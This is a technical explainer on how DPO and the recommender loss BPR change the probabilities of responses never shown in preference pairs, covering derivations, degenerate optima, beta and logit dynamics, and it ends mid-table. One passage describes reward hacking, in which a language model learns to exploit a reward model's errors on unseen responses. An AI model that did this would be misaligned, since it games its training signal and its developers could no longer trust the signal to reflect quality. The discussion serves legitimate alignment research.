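# What pairwise preference losses do to responses never shown during training

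## Background: learning from pairs in language models and in recommenders

Pairwise preference training adjusts a machine-learning model using pairs of outputs for the same input, with a label marking the better output in each pair. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, falls as the model scores the better output further above the worse one. For large language models, the best-known loss of this kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which developers apply late in training to make answers more helpful, honest or safe. Recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or films for users of a video service, have used a loss of almost the same form since 2009.

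In both fields, the training pairs cover a very small part of what the system can output. A pairwise loss has no term for the other outputs, but training still changes their scores because the same parameters produce all the scores.

### How a language model assigns probability to a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

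$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $V$ is the vocabulary size. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit to 3 increases the first token's probability to 0.84 and lowers the others to 0.11 and 0.04, even though their logits are unchanged. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels.

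The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the model. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

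A language model can produce far more responses than a preference dataset can contain. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open Swiss models with a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which allows more than $10^{511}$ different sequences of 100 tokens. The models' preference dataset has 245,898 pairs, so it contains fewer than half a million responses.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

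A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In the classic procedure, a model responds to the prompt twice and a human labeller picks the better response. Today another model often does the labelling. Xu and colleagues gathered responses from a pool of 24 models and had a large language model rate them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, they kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

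To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters. If every response to a prompt gained ten points of reward, the model would predict exactly the same labels.

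### The DPO loss and its derivation

Before DPO, developers usually trained on preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Then they had the language model generate answers and adjusted it toward those with high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the pairs can replace both steps.

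Their derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and the constant $\beta$ sets its price. Merging the two averages turns the objective into

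$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$: the reference model, with the probability of each response scaled up or down according to its reward.

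Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, since it runs over every response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and to maximize the likelihood of the labels. The result is the DPO loss, which compares a score $s_\theta$ for the two responses of each pair:

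$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sum is over the $N$ pairs in the dataset, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The score $s_\theta$ is a response's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards.

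Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training moves the log-probabilities to −49 and −55, the implicit rewards become 0.1 and −0.7, the margin rises to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.37. A smaller $\beta$ lets the trained model move further from the reference model. To reach a margin of 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 0.2 when $\beta$ is 5. Developers have used both values in 2026.

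The cancellation of $Z(x)$ reduces the compute DPO needs, and it also removes every response outside the pairs from the formula. The RLHF objective averages over everything the model might write, and its penalty applies to the whole distribution, whereas the DPO loss uses the reference model only at the responses in the pairs. On a finite dataset, many different models can minimize the DPO loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out that some of them put nearly all their probability on responses outside the data.

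### Recommenders and Bayesian Personalized Ranking

A recommender ranks a catalogue of items for each user. It seldom has explicit ratings, so it usually learns from implicit feedback, such as clicks, viewing times and purchases. These records contain only positive cases. A user who has not bought a book may dislike it or may not have come across it yet.

Earlier methods labelled every purchase 1 and every other combination of user and item 0, and trained a model to reproduce the labels. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012; first presented in 2009) pointed out in *BPR* that the items the model will later have to rank are all labelled 0, so a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would give them all the same score. Such methods produced useful rankings only because they used techniques that prevent overfitting.

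Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), trains on triples $(u,i,j)$: a user $u$, an item $i$ that the user bought or clicked, and an item $j$ that the user did not. It assumes that the user prefers $i$ to $j$, and it gives this preference a probability of $\sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj})$, where $\hat{x}_{ui}$ is the model's score for item $i$ and user $u$. Written as a loss to minimize, the criterion is

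$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \log \sigma\big(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}\big) + \lambda \lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the parameters and the last term, with its weight $\lambda$, discourages large ones.

Many kinds of model can produce the score. Matrix factorization, a standard choice, learns a short vector for each user and each item (16 numbers long in one experiment by Rendle and colleagues), and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. There are far too many triples to use them all, so training samples them at random. Each step changes the user's vector, which changes that user's scores for items across the catalogue.

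BPR never compares two items that the user hasn't interacted with, because the data give no reason to prefer either. The recommender must later rank these same pairs, so it depends on how training generalizes to comparisons it never made. This is why results from recommenders are relevant to language models.

### The two losses side by side

Both losses take the difference between two scores, the margin $m$, pass it through the logistic function and take the negative logarithm. Both also weight each pair's update in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$, so a pair in the wrong order gets a large weight and a pair already in the right order by a wide margin gets almost none.

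| | Recommender trained with BPR | Language model trained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Input | user $u$ | prompt $x$ |
| Candidate output | item $i$ | response $y$ |
| Preferred member of a pair | item the user clicked or bought | chosen response |
| Other member | item without a recorded click or purchase | rejected response |
| Score | $\hat{x}_{ui}$, for example a dot product | implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
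| All candidates | the catalogue | the response space: every possible token sequence |
| Restraint on training | penalty on large parameters | reference model and $\beta$ |

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, formalize the link between DPO and BPR. They use a language model as the recommender. The prompt lists what a user has watched or bought, and the response is the title of the next item. If the reference model has learned nothing about recommendation and gives every title about the same probability, its contribution cancels in the margin. The implicit reward then serves as the BPR score, and DPO becomes a special case of BPR. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, also compared BPR with a DPO-type loss and found the same basic idea in both.

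The condition about the reference model matters because an ordinary language model's distribution over responses is far from uniform. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model, not how high it is. A response whose probability rises from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-30}$ has a large implicit reward, even though in practice no user will ever see it. A recommender shows the items with the highest scores, whereas a language model samples responses by probability, so the closest counterpart of an item's rank is a response's probability.

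Two more differences limit the analogy. Matrix factorization scores have no fixed sum, while the softmax in a language model makes the probabilities of all outputs sum to one. Recommenders can also draw the less preferred item in a pair from the whole catalogue, whereas a language model's rejected responses are only the few that somebody wrote or sampled.

### Three meanings of "never shown"

A response can be missing from the training pairs in different ways, and the differences decide what training can do to it.

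- Absent for this prompt, present for others. A stock refusal may be the rejected response to a harmless question about cooking and appear in no pair for a question about medicine. Updates made for the cooking question can still reach it through the shared parameters.
- Present only as chosen. The response occurs in pairs but never in the rejected role, so the loss has a term that pushes it up and none that pushes it down.
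- Absent from all pairs. The loss has no term for the response under any prompt. Only the softmax and the shared parameters can move it.

A response is strictly unseen for a prompt if no pair for that prompt contains it, whether as chosen or rejected. A response that appears only as chosen has therefore been seen for its prompt, but never used as a negative. Some datasets produce this pattern by design. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a preference set in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Any stylistic habit peculiar to the larger model will appear only in the chosen responses.

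Whether something was shown during training also depends on whether we count complete responses or their parts. Long responses rarely recur word for word, so almost every complete response is absent from the training pairs. Most of its tokens and phrases still occur many times in those pairs, in both preferred and rejected responses. A basic recommender has no such overlap, because it treats each item as an indivisible entry in a list.

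### Pairwise training in current open models

Some language models are trained without a pairwise stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the training of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as a sequence of supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) and reinforcement learning, with no pairwise step. According to *Olmo 3*, most developers of open reasoning models had left out preference tuning. The makers of the leading commercial models do not disclose their methods, so the public evidence comes from open models.

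Several of these do train on pairs. The Olmo 3 reasoning models go through DPO on 200,000 prompts between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training the model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but using Qwen3 32B's answers as the chosen responses in pairs made it better. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a short DPO run between distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and reinforcement learning. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage for writing, instruction following and safety. When the chosen responses were refusals written by people, to which the model assigned low probability, the refusal rate rose sharply and the model lost earlier abilities. Refusals that the model had generated itself did not cause these problems.

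Side effects of a DPO stage can come from something other than the loss. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on 150,000 pairs from the Olmo project, and the model at first became less accurate. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A routine that balances the load among the subnetworks had been left on, and it changed the first-choice subnetwork for 54% of tokens. Switching it off cut the figure to 5%, and DPO then improved the quality of responses while preserving reasoning.

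Other developers use online DPO, which samples responses from the model during training, so the pairs are on-policy. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of Mistral models, reports online DPO as the last training stage for both the instruction-following and the reasoning versions. The model answers each prompt twice, a reward model ranks the answers, and an answer stuck in an endless loop automatically counts as rejected. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) reports that the same method reduced endless outputs to 3.8%.

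For the smaller Apertus model, Xu and colleagues sampled 12 answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst, so the other ten never entered the loss. The larger model gave short, brittle answers under online DPO alone, so they trained it on fixed pairs first. Preference training raised the average benchmark score from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. It also raised scores by 4.2 and 6.6 points when the models reasoned at length before answering, a mode that was switched off during preference training. Responses of a kind absent from every pair therefore improved, but benchmark averages do not show which of those responses became more or less likely.

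## What the loss leaves undetermined

### Many distributions with the same loss

For each training pair, the DPO loss depends on two of the model's probabilities, and only through their ratio. Rearranging the margin makes this visible:

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The reference model never changes, so the last term is a constant. If training multiplies the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same factor, the margin and the loss stay the same. Probabilities must sum to one, so when that factor is below one, the probability removed from the pair goes to other responses.

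Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25, and that the dataset has one pair for the prompt. Two trained models could look like this:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen response U | Unseen response V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

In both models the chosen response is 59 times as likely as the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both have a margin of 0.41 and a loss of 0.51. But model A gives the chosen response 59% of the time and model B only 6%, a large difference that a user would notice. Model B usually answers with U, and the loss is the same whether U is an excellent answer or nonsense. A loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, would be 0.53 for model A and 2.83 for model B.

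Many more distributions share this loss. The chosen and rejected responses can have any total probability above zero, as long as their ratio is 59, and the model can divide the rest between U and V in any way. With $K$ possible responses, a distribution has $K-1$ free probabilities, but one pair constrains only one ratio. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination.

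In BPR, too, a user's scores for both items in a triple can fall by the same amount without changing the pairwise part of the loss, but both items may then drop below others in the catalogue.

### The global optima on a finite dataset

Models A and B have equal losses, but neither is at the minimum. Training further toward the minimum does not remove the freedom, as Fisch and colleagues prove for a simplified case. They leave out the prompt, assume that no response occurs in more than one pair, and give the model a separate parameter for every response, so that the probabilities can take any values that sum to one.

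Because no response recurs, the model can fit each pair's margin independently. The loss on a pair, $-\log \sigma(m)$, falls toward zero as the margin grows but doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. Every pair therefore has an infinite margin at every global minimum, whatever the value of $\beta$ (the paper's Proposition 1).

Corollary 1 translates this into probabilities. The chosen response's probability can't exceed one, so the ratio of chosen to rejected can only become infinite if the rejected response's probability goes to zero. A model is therefore a global minimizer if and only if it gives zero probability to every rejected response and more than zero to every chosen response. In the four-response example, these two distributions both qualify:

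- 0.98 for the chosen response, 0 for the rejected one, and 0.01 each for U and V
- 0.000001 for the chosen response, 0 for the rejected one, and the rest for U

A softmax with finite logits never assigns a response exactly zero probability, so training can approach these minima but not reach them. Real networks also share parameters between responses, so they can't set each probability separately. Fisch and colleagues argue that their case is still close to practice, because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. The corollary describes every model that minimizes the loss, but the one that gradient descent approaches depends on the softmax and the shared parameters.

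The infinite margins come from having a single label per pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a finite difference in reward means some labellers will prefer the other response. A single label contains no such disagreement, so the best fit is a preference probability of 1, which requires an infinite difference. If 100 labellers had judged the pair and 70 had preferred the chosen response, the best-fitting margin would be $\log(70/30)$, or 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's would settle at about 4,800 times its value under the reference model.

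More labels would give the ratio of the two responses' probabilities a finite target, but they would not fix the probabilities themselves. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same is true of several relatives of DPO, including Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains toward a fixed, finite margin. Each pair still supplies only one equation for two unknown probabilities, so both can approach zero together and still satisfy it.

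### Why beta changes the speed and not the destination

A high $\beta$ does not rule out extreme solutions under the DPO loss, even though $\beta$ weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the RLHF objective. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ only multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios. For any positive $\beta$, the loss approaches zero only as that difference grows without limit, so the set of global minima in Corollary 1 is the same for a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 5.

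The value of $\beta$ affects how far the model has moved by the time the loss is small. The loss falls to 0.01 when the two log-ratios differ by 46 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 0.92 if $\beta$ is 5. By then the weight on the pair's update has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01, so further training changes the model very slowly. A run of ordinary length with a large $\beta$ tends to end near the reference model because its updates shrink early.

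Asadi and colleagues observed this effect on responses outside the training data. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, with DPO at several values of $\beta$. For each test prompt, they sampled 32 responses from the trained model and averaged $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. Larger values of $\beta$ gave smaller divergences, although the loss has no term for the sampled responses. They suggest that DPO does little to push probability toward responses very different from those in the pairs. So in practice $\beta$ restrains the whole distribution, but the restraint depends on how long training lasts and how the network generalizes.

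### A penalty that covers only the responses in the pairs

DPO's inventors derived the loss from an objective that penalizes movement anywhere in the distribution. Asadi and colleagues show that a much weaker objective leads to the same loss. They keep the average reward but restrict the penalty to $S_x$, the set of chosen and rejected responses in the dataset for prompt $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

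Unseen responses earn reward under this objective but incur no penalty. To find the best model, one adds a multiplier $\mu$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one and sets the derivative for each response to zero. For a response in $S_x$ this gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Subtracting the equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response removes $\mu$ and the constant. The reward difference then equals $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios, as in the original derivation. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the standard DPO loss.

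The two objectives have very different optima. In the following example, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model again gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25.

| Response | Reward | Optimum with the penalty on all responses | Optimum with the penalty on the pair only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2 | 0.237 | 0.034 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Unseen response U | 3 | 0.644 | 0.962 |
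| Unseen response V | 1 | 0.087 | 0 |

The DPO loss is the same at both optima because the chosen response is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one in each. Under the full penalty, every response gets a share of the probability that depends on its reward. Under the restricted penalty, U gets all the probability outside the pair, because it has the highest reward and the penalty doesn't limit its probability.

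In general, let $\hat r$ be the highest reward among the unseen responses. If $\hat r$ is large enough, the restricted objective gives each response in the pairs the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \hat r)/\beta - 1}$$

and the highest-reward unseen responses receive everything left over. When no response in the pairs has a reward above $\hat r$, the exponent is at most −1. Every response in the pairs, including the chosen one, then falls to at most $1/e$ of its reference probability, or about 37%.

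In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) consider this condition mild because a prompt usually has only two responses in the dataset, and some other response probably has a higher reward than either. They also extend the result to penalties other than KL, which explains where the 37% comes from. If $t$ is the ratio of a response's current probability to its reference probability, its contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to $t \log t$. This function is negative at its minimum, $t = 1/e$ (about 0.37). Lowering both responses' probabilities from their reference values can therefore reduce a penalty computed on the pair alone.

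The full KL divergence gives no such reward, because it can't be negative. If the responses in the pair contribute a negative amount, the unseen responses must contribute a positive amount at least as large. For models A and B, the difference is easy to calculate (before multiplying by $\beta$):

| | Contribution of the pair | Contribution of U and V | Full KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.47 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
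| Model B | −0.09 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

A penalty on the pair alone favours model B, and the full penalty favours model A. The DPO loss is the same for both.

The DPO loss follows equally well from the original objective and the restricted one, so this derivation doesn't prove that DPO moves models toward the optimum of the restricted objective. It does show that deriving DPO from RLHF is not enough to guarantee that unseen responses stay near the reference model. In the paper's training runs, the sum of the log-ratios for the chosen and rejected responses fell sharply, which is consistent with the restricted objective but also with other explanations.

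### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine a different gap between the methods. At the RLHF optimum, the log-ratio of chosen to rejected equals its value under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

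If the rejected response is much more likely than the chosen one under the reference model, the reward term may be too small to reverse the order. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −60 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one, the reward difference is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-ratio of chosen to rejected rises from −20 to −10, so the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely, even though the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the region where the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since the start of training but is still less likely than it.

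They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks every chosen response above its rejected partner. This claim is stronger than the algebra supports. The equation above holds whether the log-ratio is positive or negative, so with enough labels for the pair, DPO would reach the same ratio as RLHF in this example too, and both methods would prefer the wrong response. The condition determines whether their shared optimum ranks the responses as the labels do. A separate difference arises when a pair has only one label, because DPO then keeps widening the margin beyond the RLHF optimum.

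Training pairs determine a complete probability distribution over responses only if the comparison graph is connected. In this graph, each response is a point and each training pair is a line between two points. The graph is connected if the lines link every point to every other, directly or through intermediate points. If the pairs determine the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the ratio for $y_2$ and $y_3$, multiplying the two gives the ratio for $y_1$ and $y_3$. Once all the ratios are known, they determine every probability, because probabilities sum to one. An unseen response has no line to any other, so nothing determines the ratio of its probability to the others.

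The effect of the data can be set out in four steps, assuming that the model can represent any distribution and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model:

| Pairs for a prompt | What minimizing the DPO loss determines |
|---|---|
| One pair with one label | The rejected response goes to zero; the chosen response only has to stay above zero |
| One pair with many, partly conflicting labels | The ratio of chosen to rejected |
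| A connected set of such pairs | All ratios within the set, but not its total probability |
| Connected pairs that include every possible response | The complete distribution, which equals the RLHF solution |

The last row gives the main counterargument to the results on degenerate optima. Fisch and colleagues prove a version of it for a related loss that trains the model to match known reward differences. They assume that all rewards are finite, the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, and the data cover every pair of responses. The RLHF solution matches all the differences, so its loss is zero. Any other model with zero loss must have the same log-ratio for every pair, so its probabilities can differ from those of the RLHF solution only by a common factor. That factor must be 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The same reasoning applies to DPO if each pair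 has enough labels to reveal the true preference probability.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. One part uses the labels to raise the probability of responses that win more often than average and lower the probability of those that win less often. The other is a regularizer that penalizes differences between implicit rewards and needs no labels. If the regularizer covers every possible response, it reaches zero only when the model equals the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, so both probabilities in a pair can again shift by the same factor without changing the loss.

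They then work out what a complete regularizer would do when only a few responses have labels. If an optimum exists, every unseen response has the same ratio of current to reference probability, a constant $C$. The ratio is above $C$ for responses that win more often than average and below $C$ for those that win less often. In the four-response example, U and V would have to remain equally likely, because they were equally likely under the reference model. The distribution 0.59, 0.01, 0.20 and 0.20 has the required form, with $C = 0.8$, but models A and B do not.

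No language-model dataset comes close to covering every possible response. Sampling extra responses for the regularizer helps only partly. Guo and colleagues point out that generation is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training and that a finite sample still omits most responses. Recommenders have less of this problem because BPR's random draws can pair any catalogue item with something the user has chosen.

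### A KL penalty on the model's own samples

RLHF computes its penalty on responses sampled from the current model, so it doesn't need pairs that cover every response. An unseen response that gains a lot of probability will soon appear among the samples.

Among 32 samples from model B, about 27 would be U. Each would add $\log(0.84/0.25)$, or 1.21, to the sum that estimates the KL divergence. The penalty would therefore discourage the shift toward U even though U appears in no training pair. With DPO on a fixed dataset, developers can calculate the same estimate to monitor a run, as Asadi and colleagues did, but the loss doesn't include it.

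A KL penalty estimated from samples has less effect on rare responses. If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, its contribution to the KL divergence is only about 0.0009, and more than 99% of 32-sample batches would contain no such response. The penalty limits large shifts of probability mass, but it can still allow rare responses that matter when millions of people use a model.

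The reward model has to extrapolate from its training pairs to unseen responses, so its scores for them can also be wrong. Guo and colleagues note that these scores can be unreliable outside the training distribution, and that a language model may then learn to exploit the errors, which is known as reward hacking. At the RLHF optimum, if the reward model overrates a response by $\varepsilon$, the response's probability rises by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ relative to correctly scored responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an error of 0.5 gives a factor of about 148.

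Using an explicit reward model still has an advantage over fitting the pairs directly, because its scores are finite and matching them doesn't require infinite margins. Fisch and colleagues tested how much this helps when the preference data are skewed. They took pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled them with a reward model that served as the ground truth, and built training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained some language models on a reward model's score differences and others on the labels with DPO.

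When the shorter summary won at least half the comparisons in the training data, even though longer summaries were generally better under the ground truth, the models trained on reward scores did better than those trained with DPO. Combining five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, generally worked better than using one, which suggests that a single reward model had passed on some of the bias in its data. The gain was small on a dataset of helpfulness preferences without an added bias, where the model trained with the combined reward models beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for the DPO model.

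## How a training step moves probability

### One logit for each response

Many distributions minimize the DPO loss, so the outcome of training depends on the path that gradient descent takes. That path is easiest to follow in a model with a separate logit for every response to a prompt and one softmax over all of them. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is then the difference between two logits, so the margin is $\beta(z_w - z_l)$ plus a constant. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by

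$$\Delta z_w = +d, \qquad \Delta z_l = -d, \qquad \Delta z_u = 0, \qquad d = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

where $u$ stands for any unseen response. The softmax then gives the new probabilities:

$$p_w' = \frac{p_w e^{d}}{G}, \qquad p_l' = \frac{p_l e^{-d}}{G}, \qquad p_u' = \frac{p_u}{G}$$

$$G = 1 + p_w\,(e^{d}-1) - p_l\,(1-e^{-d})$$

The rejected response always loses probability, and the chosen response always gains it, because $G$ is smaller than $e^d$ whenever $p_w$ is below one. The step divides the probability of every unseen response by the same $G$, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same.

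Unseen responses gain if $G$ is below one, which requires $p_w(e^d-1) < p_l(1-e^{-d})$. The right-hand side equals $p_l e^{-d}(e^d-1)$, so the condition simplifies to

$$p_l > e^{d}\, p_w$$

Raising the chosen logit takes probability from all other responses, and lowering the rejected logit gives probability to all others. The second effect is larger only if the rejected response is sufficiently more likely than the chosen one. With $d = 0.5$, the rejected response must be at least 1.65 times as likely:

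| | Chosen | Rejected | All unseen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| After the step | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Before the step, roles swapped | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| After the step, roles swapped | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

In the first case, unseen responses gain probability only temporarily. Their share peaks at 0.56, when the chosen and rejected responses are equally likely, then shrinks toward zero as the chosen response approaches a probability of one. Gradient descent on separate logits therefore approaches the minimum that developers want.

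In the four-response example, separate logits trained with the same loss as models A and B would give a probability of 0.78 to the chosen response, 0.01 to the rejected one and 0.10 each to U and V. They could not produce either model, because both models make U more likely than V, although the two started equally likely, and model B also lowers the probability of the chosen response.

### Before and after two responses diverge

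For every context, a language model uses a softmax to compute the probabilities of the next token. The context is the prompt and the tokens written so far. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response begins "The capital is Canberra" and the rejected one begins "The capital is Sydney, which lies on the coast". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

Both responses begin with "The capital is", which adds the same amount to both log-probabilities, so these words cancel in the margin and contribute no gradient. The next word is "Canberra" in the preferred response and "Sydney" in the rejected one. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of current probabilities. Both words follow the same context, so subtracting the gradient for "Sydney" from the one for "Canberra"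 cancels the probabilities and leaves $+1$ for the "Canberra" logit, $-1$ for the "Sydney" logit and 0 for the rest. If the logits can change independently, a training step therefore leaves the other cities' logits unchanged, but their probabilities rise if "Sydney" is sufficiently more likely than "Canberra".

After that word, the contexts differ and nothing cancels:

| Position | Change in the logits |
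|---|---|
| Words that both responses share at the start | None |
| First word that differs | Chosen token up by $d$, rejected token down by $d$ |
| Later words of the chosen response | Its token up by $d(1-p)$; every other token $k$ down by $d\,p_k$ |
| Later words of the rejected response | Its token down by $d(1-p)$; every other token $k$ up by $d\,p_k$ |

The last row contains only a downward push. Training lowers the probability of "lies", "on" and "the" in the context of the wrong answer, although the words themselves are harmless. The logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the logit of the most likely alternative rises the most.

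If every context had its own logits, these reductions would affect the output only after the model had started to write about Sydney. With only one preference pair for the prompt, the chosen response would still become more probable at every training step. Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable while the loss improves, therefore requires parameters shared across contexts. One cause of this displacement is similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses.

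### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed the pure push-down and named its result the squeezing effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1. The first three logits rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08, and the last falls by 0.98. The table compares the result with two other updates of the same size:

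| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
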